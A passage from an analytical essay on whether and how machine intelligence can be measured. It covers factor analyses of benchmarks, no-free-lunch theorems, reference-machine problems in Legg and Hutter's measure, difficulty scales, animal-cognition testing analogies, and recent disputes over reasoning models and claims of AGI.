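The second-largest component in Epoch AI's analysis slightly favours the contingent world. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This suggests that companies get the particular abilities they work on. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI also mentions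 that early language models trained only to predict the next word outperformed many specialized programs, which is evidence for the deep world.

Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual new benchmark also follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual. A developer could run a more direct test by training a model on one skill and checking which others improved.

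The tests may also measure something other than intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai's *Defining intelligence* (2024) treats artificial general intelligence as the variance shared by AI systems' test scores, so a group of weak models could show it. But they think current evidence better supports the term "artificial achievement", because a test of intelligence needs new problems and a model may have trained on similar ones. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, and call it "artificial general ability".

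None of these analyses puts people and models on the same scale. A factor found among models describes how models differ from one another, just as *g* describes differences among people. Ranking every language model by general ability might still not show whether the top one was "more intelligent than us", because its strengths and weaknesses might be nothing like a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weighting applies most strongly to such comparisons between people and models.

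### Profiles instead of totals

A capability profile lists a separate score for each ability and gives no total. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes one that would also cover how a system behaves under pressure. It would include calibration (whether the system is right as often as its stated confidence implies) and resistance to suggestion (whether it keeps a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one).

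Suppose two models each answer 80% of medical questions correctly. One labels all its answers certain, while the other labels only its correct answers certain and the rest uncertain. They would tie in a ranking by accuracy, but a doctor could use the second model much more safely because she would know which answers to check.

A profile is harder to use than a ranking. Buyers often can't tell from it which model is better until they know what the model is for, and most don't want to read forty numbers. Epoch AI's single index partly solves this. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into the score that a model with that value should get on each benchmark. A buyer can then look for the abilities where a particular model does much better or worse than predicted.

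Somebody still has to decide which abilities to list. A mathematician who wants proofs that a computer can check may not care whether a model sounds overconfident, but the doctor would.

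## Can a measure avoid choosing which tasks count?

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Counting all these environments equally would not work, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner would then get the same score.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these theorems in 1997, for methods that search for good solutions. A similar result holds for learning, and we can check it in a very small case. Suppose a task assigns 0 or 1 to each of two points. The learner sees the value at the first point and guesses the value at the second. There are only four such tasks:

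| First value | Second value | Learner that repeats the first value | Learner that always guesses 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | right | right |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Every learner is right on exactly two tasks. A learner that sees a 0 can't tell the first task from the second, so any guess is right on one and wrong on the other. The same goes for the last two tasks when it sees a 1. More data doesn't help. With ten points there are 1,024 tasks, and a learner that has seen nine values is still right on exactly 512 of them.

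The result depends on scoring only the values that the learner hasn't seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares this to studying only search methods that never try the same point twice. If the score also included recall of values already seen, a learner with a memory would beat one without.

With unequal weights, we can rank the learners. If the first and last tasks count for 40% each and the middle two for 10% each, the learner that repeats the first value scores 80%, and the one that always guesses the opposite scores 20%. If we swap the weights, the scores swap too. The learners haven't changed, so the ranking depends on which tasks we weight most heavily.

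These theorems would imply that no learner is better than another only if the problems we face were spread evenly over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Fewer than one in 500 strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few short programs to produce more of them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that the practical relevance of such theorems depends on which problems occur in the real world and how well a learner's built-in assumptions suit them.

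*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that ignoring the structure of the world would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience. It also acknowledges a difficulty that the philosopher David Hume raised. We expect the world to stay orderly because it has been orderly so far, and that is already an inference from past to future. Most of us will accept the inference anyway, but the measure needs this assumption about the world.

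### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that weighting by simplicity produces a "free lunch", meaning that some learners do better than others on average. Such weighting seems less arbitrary than choosing tasks by hand, because it favours patterns in general rather than a particular kind, such as those in chess or music.

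But the length of a description depends on the language, or reference machine, in which we write it. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. For any two universal reference machines U and V, meaning machines that can run any program, there is a constant *c* such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ *c*, for every x

K_U(x) is the length of the shortest description of x on machine U, and K_V(x) is the length on V. The constant is the length of a program that lets one machine run anything written for the other. If U needs a 2,000-bit program to run what was written for V, then any description that works on V will work on U with 2,000 extra bits, which hardly matters for a description a billion bits long.

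The constant also does little harm in prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor based on simplicity makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that follows a computable rule, and that changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant.

For ranking agents, though, the constant can be decisive, because every extra bit halves an environment's weight. In the earlier example of two agents and three environments, B ranked above A, by 0.4875 to 0.4375. Suppose that on another machine the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the third takes 1, so their weights change places:

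| Environment | Old weight | New weight | A's reward | B's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A still gets 0.4375, but B now gets 0.1125 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.1875. No description has changed by more than 2 bits, and A is now far ahead.

If no description changes by more than *c* bits, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^*c*, and neither does any agent's total. The ranking of two agents therefore can't reverse if one's score is more than 4^*c* times the other's. That threshold is 16 times when *c* = 2, but about 10⁶⁰ times when *c* = 100, which is far too high for the theorem to guarantee the order of two agents of even roughly similar ability.

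### Bad reference machines

Hutter, who helped invent the measure, showed with Leike that the choice of machine can go badly wrong. They describe their results as "entirely negative".

In their main construction, they pick any policy a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button, and choose a machine that gives heavy weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, uses the machine's weights as its starting beliefs, so it is almost certain that pressing anything else would end its rewards. It keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so. It never learns that its belief is false, because it would have to press something else to find out.

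Such an AIXI can do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict a string of bits, and the built-in policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI will stick to the policy and earn an average of 1/3, although it could earn about 1/2 by guessing at random.

An AIXI built on one machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a measure that uses another. Any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest score if the measure's machine is chosen to suit it. To see why, suppose 99.9% of the weight falls on an environment where pressing one button first earns full reward for ever and pressing the other first earns none. An agent that happens to press the right button scores above 0.999, and one that doesn't scores below 0.001, however intelligent it is otherwise.

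Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly that agent's choices and punishes all others. A measure that avoided weights by ranking agents on this condition would therefore never place one agent above another.

The remaining option is to find a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried this in 2010 by giving each machine a probability according to how easily other machines could simulate it. He wanted probabilities that would stay stable under repeated simulation, but none exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from an agreed standard. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard. The restriction also may not exclude the threatening machines. Running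 ordinary programs on one can take as few as 10 extra bits, and the translation program in the other direction needn't be very long if the built-in policy is as simple as doing nothing.

Leike and Hutter designed these machines to cause problems, and people are unlikely to choose one by accident. Legg and Veness found that small changes to their test made little difference to the ranking of six agents. The proofs therefore leave open whether ordinary programming languages would give similar rankings. But they do show that using description length isn't enough to make a measure objective, because someone also has to rule out the bad machines.

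### Software and what runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, takes the problem to be wider than AIXI. He writes a system's performance informally as

f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it acts. If a program steers a cart by sending 1 for left and 0 for right, and somebody connects the wires the other way round, the same program will drive the cart into a wall. So we can't say how intelligent f₁ is without specifying f₂. Bennett calls the habit of ignoring this "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

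For practical tests, the remedy is to score the whole system and report its components. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, mean little unless we know which harness it used. Bennett's point is a stronger objection to a theoretical measure that scores a policy alone.

Bennett's own alternative describes the mind as part of the environment and defines intelligence as the ability to generalize from few examples. Among the rules that fit the examples, a learner should choose the one that excludes the least, rather than the shortest. Bennett proves that this is the best strategy if all tasks are equally likely, which he assumes because any other assumption would give the environment a preference for some goals over others.

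Treating all tasks as equally likely is also a weighting, however, and it depends on how we divide up the tasks. If a vocabulary has the words "red" and "blue", half of the colour-finding tasks concern blue things. If it has "red", "light blue" and "dark blue", two-thirds of them do. Bennett defines tasks relative to a vocabulary, so anyone who applies his measure to an actual system has to choose one. His equal weights don't conflict with the no-free-lunch result, because his tasks can have several correct outputs and a less restrictive rule is correct for more tasks.

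### Other ways to choose tasks

Chollet's solution is to choose tasks that matter to people. He makes this choice openly, but it raises the difficulties already discussed of deciding which people and which of their tasks count. Three other approaches would depend less on human preference.

One option is to rely on the regularities of the physical world. Objects fall, heat spreads and most things stay where they are, whether or not people are around. A learner that expects such regularities has an advantage in any real environment, and a measure could give more weight to tasks that contain them. This would exclude most of the patternless tasks behind the no-free-lunch theorems.

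We would still have to choose which parts of the world to sample. If we picked locations at random by volume, nearly all the tasks would take place in empty space. If we picked places where living things are, bacteria would supply most of the tasks. Physics also doesn't determine what counts as success. We can use it to predict when a falling glass will hit the floor, but a person who wants to save the glass and a person who wants to hear it smash have different tasks.

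The second approach measures how difficult tasks are, so that the result depends less on how many of each kind the examiner includes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for the demands that a question makes. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+". A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

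The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on the scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers call the rated collection ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint of the work, which was later published in *Nature* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. For example, Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the relevant science questions right, and its ability on the scale for knowledge of natural science was 4.3. If an examiner repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a score based on a population, the estimate also doesn't depend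 on which other models take the test.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They report the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Pure guessing would give 0.5. They compared this predictor with a language model that they had trained on the text of the questions, and averaged over 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones:

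| Questions to predict | Predictor using the 18 scales | Language model trained on the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The predictor using the scales also had a rating for how hard each question was to answer correctly by guessing. It took about 4 seconds to train for each model, compared with 300 hours for the language model. Its advantage was greatest on unfamiliar material, which suggests that the scales capture something about difficulty that carries over between tests. But for the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, its accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The collection contained few questions hard enough to challenge o1, and testing newer models would require even harder ones.

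Zhou and colleagues still made several choices. They took the list of abilities from research on human psychology, animal minds and AI, and left out some human abilities, such as processing speed, that they thought weren't very informative about machines. One scale depends on how long a competent person would need to finish the task, and another on what most people in a society know. The tests use only written questions, so the scales leave out much of what a robot or an octopus does. Zhou and colleagues say there are no objectively correct levels and that human raters aren't the gold standard. They can defend the scales by their predictive accuracy, which is a better defence than taste. But predictive accuracy doesn't determine which of the 18 abilities matter most when two models are good at different ones.

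The third approach is to declare a purpose and derive the weights from it. Suppose a clinic sees 100 fractures for every tumour. Program P misses 2% of fractures and 20% of tumours, and program Q misses 4% of fractures and 5% of tumours. For every 100 fractures and one tumour, P misses 2.2 cases on average and Q misses 4.05, so P is better if every miss counts equally. If the clinic considers a missed tumour as bad as 50 missed fractures, P's misses are equivalent to 2 + 10 = 12 missed fractures and Q's to 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, so Q is better.

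Anyone can check the number of fractures per tumour in the clinic's records, but the figure of 50 is a judgement about harm, and the clinic's doctors could disagree about it. They would still know what they were disagreeing about, while people arguing over which of two systems is more intelligent often don't.

### Are people general?

The same issue led to a public argument in December 2025 between two of the best-known people in AI. Sullivan (2025) reported in *Fast Company* that Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, was arguing that even people aren't really generalists. He had taken this position before, in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called the name "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

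Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reported, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems.

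Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, and they interpret Hassabis's "general intelligence" as the ability to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

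They are right about the fraction. Suppose a task gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs, and the answers follow no pattern. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, so a person memorizing one answer per second would need almost 35,000 years. But every finite machine has the same kind of limit, so this doesn't show that people are unusually specialized.

If Hassabis's standard requires only the ability to compute anything, it has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s could do that with enough extra memory and time, and nobody considers it generally intelligent. So the important part of his claim must be that brains can *learn* so much, in which case it matters how long they take to learn it.

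Goldfeder and colleagues also say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because he loses to ordinary chess programs. His losses show that human skill is a poor upper limit. But the argument only replaces humans with strong chess programs as the comparison group, so it doesn't show that Carlsen is bad at chess by an objective standard.

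A more useful meaning of "general" lies between these two. A system could be called general if it can learn a wide variety of the tasks that actually come up, in a reasonable time. People probably meet that standard. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", so much of the argument is about what "general" means.

They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. They leave "useful" undefined and say the exact definition hardly affects their argument. But if one system learns chemistry faster and another learns housework faster, we can't say which is more adaptable overall without knowing how useful each task is. Their own argument from no free lunch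 implies that the definition matters.

They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, since no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. That would be a serious fault in an engineering target, but it is less serious in a scale, which can have a top that nothing reaches, just as physicists use a temperature scale whose zero they can't reach. Their other argument is that a system that divided its energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This assumes an equal division, but under Legg and Hutter's weights the system would do better to spend most of its energy on the simpler environments.

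A factual disagreement remains over whether a general system can beat specialists at their own tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry won't beat a specialist at either. They acknowledge that real tasks share structure and that practice on one can help with another, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't establish their prediction. They also allow an exception for a general system that contains specialized parts, which makes the prediction hard to test because almost any successful general system could turn out to have them. A fair test would have to define "specialized part" in advance and give the specialist and the general system the same total computing power for training.

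### What would settle it

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a measure can't rank learners if it counts all possible tasks equally. Researchers don't yet know how much the choice of weights matters in practice, but they could find out by checking whether different measures of intelligence agree, as different thermometers do.

For Legg and Hutter's measure, several teams could each design a simple programming language without knowing which agents they would be testing. Each team would generate environments in its own language, test the same agents and publish its ranking. A second group could write new difficulty scales without using the list of human abilities, perhaps starting from research on animals. It could then check whether the new scales predicted models' results as well as the original ones and ranked the models in much the same order. If the rankings mostly agreed, the choice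 of tasks would matter little for those systems. If systems often changed places, anyone claiming that one was more intelligent than another would need to specify the tasks.

Leike and Hutter's results show that no guarantee can cover every reference machine, but mathematicians might still find one for a limited class. It would be useful only if the reason for choosing that class didn't depend on already knowing which agents should rank highest.

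## Telling a machine's weakness from a test made for people

A test can be unfair even when people agree on which tasks count. A system can fail a task because it lacks the ability the examiner is testing, or because the task also requires something else, such as hands, good eyesight or an interest in the reward. Psychologists had this problem with animals long before machines were capable enough to test.

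### Elephants

Elephants have large brains and often use tools, but they did badly on early tests of insight, which means solving a problem suddenly, without trial and error. In the 1910s, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler saw chimpanzees use sticks and boxes to get bananas hung out of reach. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, gave three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington a similar problem. The researchers first put fruit beyond some bars and provided bamboo sticks. None of the elephants tried to reach the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves and pry at doors.

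The researchers then moved outdoors, hung fruit from a cable above trunk height, and provided sticks and something to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a plastic cube, and two females aged 33 and 61 had a metal tub. In six sessions of about 20 minutes each, Kandula failed to get the fruit. In the seventh, he rolled the cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and took the fruit. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach for blossoms on an overhanging tree. He later fetched it from a hidden passageway, and when the researchers took it away, he stood on a tractor tyre or a large ball instead.

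Foerder and colleagues think the earlier tests were unfair because they relied on sticks. Earlier researchers had treated the trunk as a hand, but an elephant looking for food uses it more like a nose, smelling and feeling with the tip. To hold a stick, it has to curl the tip back, so it loses its best senses just when it needs them.

The evidence comes from one elephant. The females never moved the tub in 28 sessions. But the 33-year-old, Kandula's mother, had moved objects and stood on them to reach things as an adolescent. So even the better test failed to detect an ability she had once shown, unless she had lost it. Kandula may also have succeeded by combining things he had already learned. *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines* mentions pigeons that solved seemingly complex problems this way, and Kandula had learned to stand on a tub for medical examinations.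 Foerder and colleagues reply that nobody had trained him to move an object first and then stand on it.

Elephants have had similar trouble with mirrors. As *Legal Personhood for Animals* explains, the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised a test in 1970 in which a researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. An animal that touches the mark presumably recognizes itself. Two Asian elephants failed an early mirror test, though they could use the mirror to find food. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tried again at the Bronx Zoo with a mirror big enough for an elephant, and one of their three elephants, Happy, touched her mark. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* calls the evidence for the species very uncertain because it comes from her alone. Yet *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues,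 2026) lists Asian elephants among the species that have shown self-recognition.

An elephant that ignores the mark in the mirror test may not recognize itself, or it may not mind a bit of dirt. Dale and Plotnik (2017) therefore tested elephants without a mirror in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*. They had elephants step onto a mat, pick up a stick tied to it, and pass the stick to an experimenter, which an elephant can't do while standing on the mat. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where they had no need to. This tests a different kind of self-awareness from the mirror test, but the design is better because it compares an elephant with itself in two conditions and doesn't depend on how a person or a chimpanzee would behave.

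### Excuses for people and excuses for machines

We also tend to overestimate the people we compare animals with. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for defining a mental ability by its human version while exaggerating how good humans are at it. If we required real insight to owe nothing to past experience, Kandula would fail, but so would a man who thinks of standing on a chair to change a light bulb, because he has stood on chairs before.

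In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied to machines the distinction between *performance* and *competence* that the linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn in 1965. Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or may have the competence but perform badly because of panic. Linguists use the distinction to explain why people struggle with some sentences even though they know the grammar. English speakers can put one clause inside another, as in "the cat that the dog chased meowed", and the same rule lets them add a third clause and a fourth. Most people soon lose track, but linguists attribute this to the limits of memory and still consider them to know the rule.

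Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers often ask whether a language model got a good score without having the ability being tested, but seldom whether it got a bad score despite having it. They call one form of anthropocentric bias *auxiliary oversight*, which is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence when something incidental may have caused it. Another form, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. They say a network can add if it has learned a general method of adding, even one that differs from ours. Memorizing a table of sums isn't enough, since the table has no answer for a sum that isn't in it.

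A model may fail a test for an incidental reason, such as too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few internal steps the model favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Small networks that have learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic may also keep making mistakes for a while because answers they memorized earlier still affect the output.

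Excuses like these are easy to invent, and a dispute about analogies shows that they can be hard to judge. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people on puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly unless they could run programs. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

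An explanation that excuses a model's failure should at least make a testable prediction. If counting is the obstacle, the model should solve the shuffled puzzles when it has a counting tool, and without the tool it should fail at other tasks that need counting. Even if both predictions came true, someone could still say that keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether we can conceive of one ability without the other. We probably can here, but we can't establish that by experiment.

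### Grammar under different conditions

Sentences with clauses inside clauses are a good test of how much conditions matter. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) gave language models sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car" and checked whether they rated "holds" or "hold" as more likely. Versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa were almost perfect without "near the cabinet", but with those three words they did worse than chance and worse than people.

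Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. He gave another language model, Chinchilla, a prompt containing two example sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that the smaller version of Chinchilla then did at least as well as people, and that the larger one beat them on almost all the nested structures. Chinchilla is a much stronger model than GPT-2, which could account for part of the difference. But both versions improved again when Lampinen put eight examples in the prompt and changed nothing else.

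The way researchers test a model also affects the result. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to any sentence. To test whether it has learned that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", we can ask it which is better, or we can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that models did worse when asked than when judged by their probabilities. Talking about grammar is a separate skill from using it, and four-year-olds can follow grammatical rules they can't explain. Hu and Levy concluded that a bad result from asking doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

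Results from newer models partly reverse this finding. Lappin describes a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, who had people and models rate how natural sentences sounded, using text published after the models' training so that none of the models had seen it. When the researchers asked InternVL3-8B for ratings, its answers had a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings, compared with 0.72 for ratings based on its probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 0.84 and 0.79. LLaVA-1.5 reached only 0.39 when asked, apparently because its developers hadn't trained it to follow instructions, but its probabilities did about as well as the other models', so using either method alone would have underrated at least one model.

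*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) presents a harder test of nested sentences, using 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Half describe likely events, such as a dog chasing a cat. The other half have the same structure but describe unlikely events, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." A model that works out who did what from the grammar should do equally well on both.

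Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on both kinds of sentence at the first two levels. From the third level they did better on the likely sentences, and by the sixth the average gap was more than nine percentage points. Accuracy fell from around 80% at the first level to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. Like the elephants on the mat, each model was compared with itself, so an unfamiliar format or an unclear instruction can't easily explain the gap. When the models could no longer follow a sentence, they seem to have relied on what usually happens.

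That is a real weakness, but it isn't clear that people do better. Only 24 volunteers took the human version, each read a single sentence, and no sentence went beyond four levels. Buckner's idealized human would answer every six-level question correctly, but I doubt many actual humans would.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't always help. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that such reasoning helped only models above a certain size. It helped fairly reliably with doubly nested sentences, but it often lowered scores on garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. Since more computation can lower a model's score, no single amount can be set in advance as fair for all tasks.

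### The Tower of Hanoi

A louder dispute in 2025 concerned reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested them on puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

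The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard for them. The Apple researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a limit that more effort wouldn't overcome.

Critics blamed the test, since a model can write only so much in one reply and a full list of moves gets very long. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes asking several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Apple's researchers replied that the failures happened well within the length limits. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within roughly the first hundred moves.

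The early mistakes show that the models weren't running out of room, but not that they had no idea how to solve the puzzle, because small slips could produce the same collapse. Suppose a solver's ability stays the same however many disks there are. If it makes the right move 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve the puzzle with five disks in 73% of attempts, seven disks in 28%, eight in 8%, and ten in about one attempt in 29,000.

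A careful person would look at the pegs and correct the mistake. A model's inability to do this is a weakness that matters, especially to anyone who wants a machine to carry out long procedures unsupervised. The program is not strong evidence of reasoning either. The *Comment* calls its own tests preliminary, and the models had probably seen the solution many times, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

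The other complaint was that Apple's experiments included puzzles with no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes. A model's failure on those puzzles doesn't measure its ability, so the results should be dropped.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a subject with an ability it lacks. Early in the twentieth century, a Berlin horse named Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see somebody who knew the answer. People unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it. Hans had learned to stop when they relaxed, which took close observation but no arithmetic.

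A language model can get answers from its training data, much as the horse Clever Hans got them from his questioners' faces. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by the psychologist Gary Marcus with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, objects that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations. The reply also cites a medical study in which models stayed accurate after researchers had left out key information. If a model can make a diagnosis without the information doctors need for it, the test has given away the answer in some other way.

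Fluent writing can mislead us in the same way, because among people it usually goes with understanding. One way to look past fluency is to measure coherence separately. Lappin describes a 2026 study by Ilinykh and colleagues, who compared 60 human stories about film clips with stories that five models wrote about the same clips. On a combined coherence score, people averaged 0.50 and the best models 0.45. The conditions mattered here too, since with a longer prompt that asked for attention to each picture, people scored 0.48 and GPT-4o 0.46.

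In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell points out that models may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. The second wording may have confused a model that knew the answer, or the first may have given the answer away. A single pair of questions can't show which explanation is right. Pfungst made progress by changing one condition at a time, such as whether the questioner knew the answer. Likewise, an examiner can change the names, the numbers and the order of the facts separately to see which changes make the model fail. If trivial changes do, the first wording probably gave the answer away.

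### The *Nature* comment

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego claimed in *Nature* that machines had achieved general intelligence, and that we would see this if we made fair comparisons and gave up our anthropocentric biases. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their argument. Their argument starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

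They then drop requirements that no individual person meets. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, lists perfection, mastery of every subject and superhuman ability among these requirements. The four also see no reason why an intelligent system must work as a brain does. They sort the evidence into three tiers: holding an adequate conversation, performing like an expert in several fields, and making revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

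They answer most objections by pointing to someone, real or imagined, with the same shortcoming. Models make things up, but people also have false memories. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who trained for ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who got there in a year.

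*Nature* published at least two replies. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accused the four of mistaking high test scores for intelligence and of weakening the definition of AGI. The other reply, Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, so we use intelligence to explain what people do. We built language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what they do.

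### Disagreements about evidence

Some of these disputes concern facts about the models. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say models are unreliable when a problem is new, and that high scores on familiar tests hide this. The four think the models' abilities are general. ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of that disagreement because its games are unfamiliar. When it launched, a month after the comment, the best model scored under 1%, which supported the critics. Models have scored much higher since then, which supports the four, though later models' scores can't show that the February models were already generally intelligent.

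Whether models' confidence matches their accuracy is another factual question. The *Nature* critics cite an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while models gave confident answers. The critics present this as proof that the underlying processes differ. I think it more usefully shows that the *outputs* differ, because confidence is part of an answer. To answer this objection, the four would need to show that models are right about as often as their confidence implies, rather than point out that people misremember things.

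The critics' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but a firm may be slow to use a capable system because of its customers, its lawyers or its old software.

### Disagreements about the word

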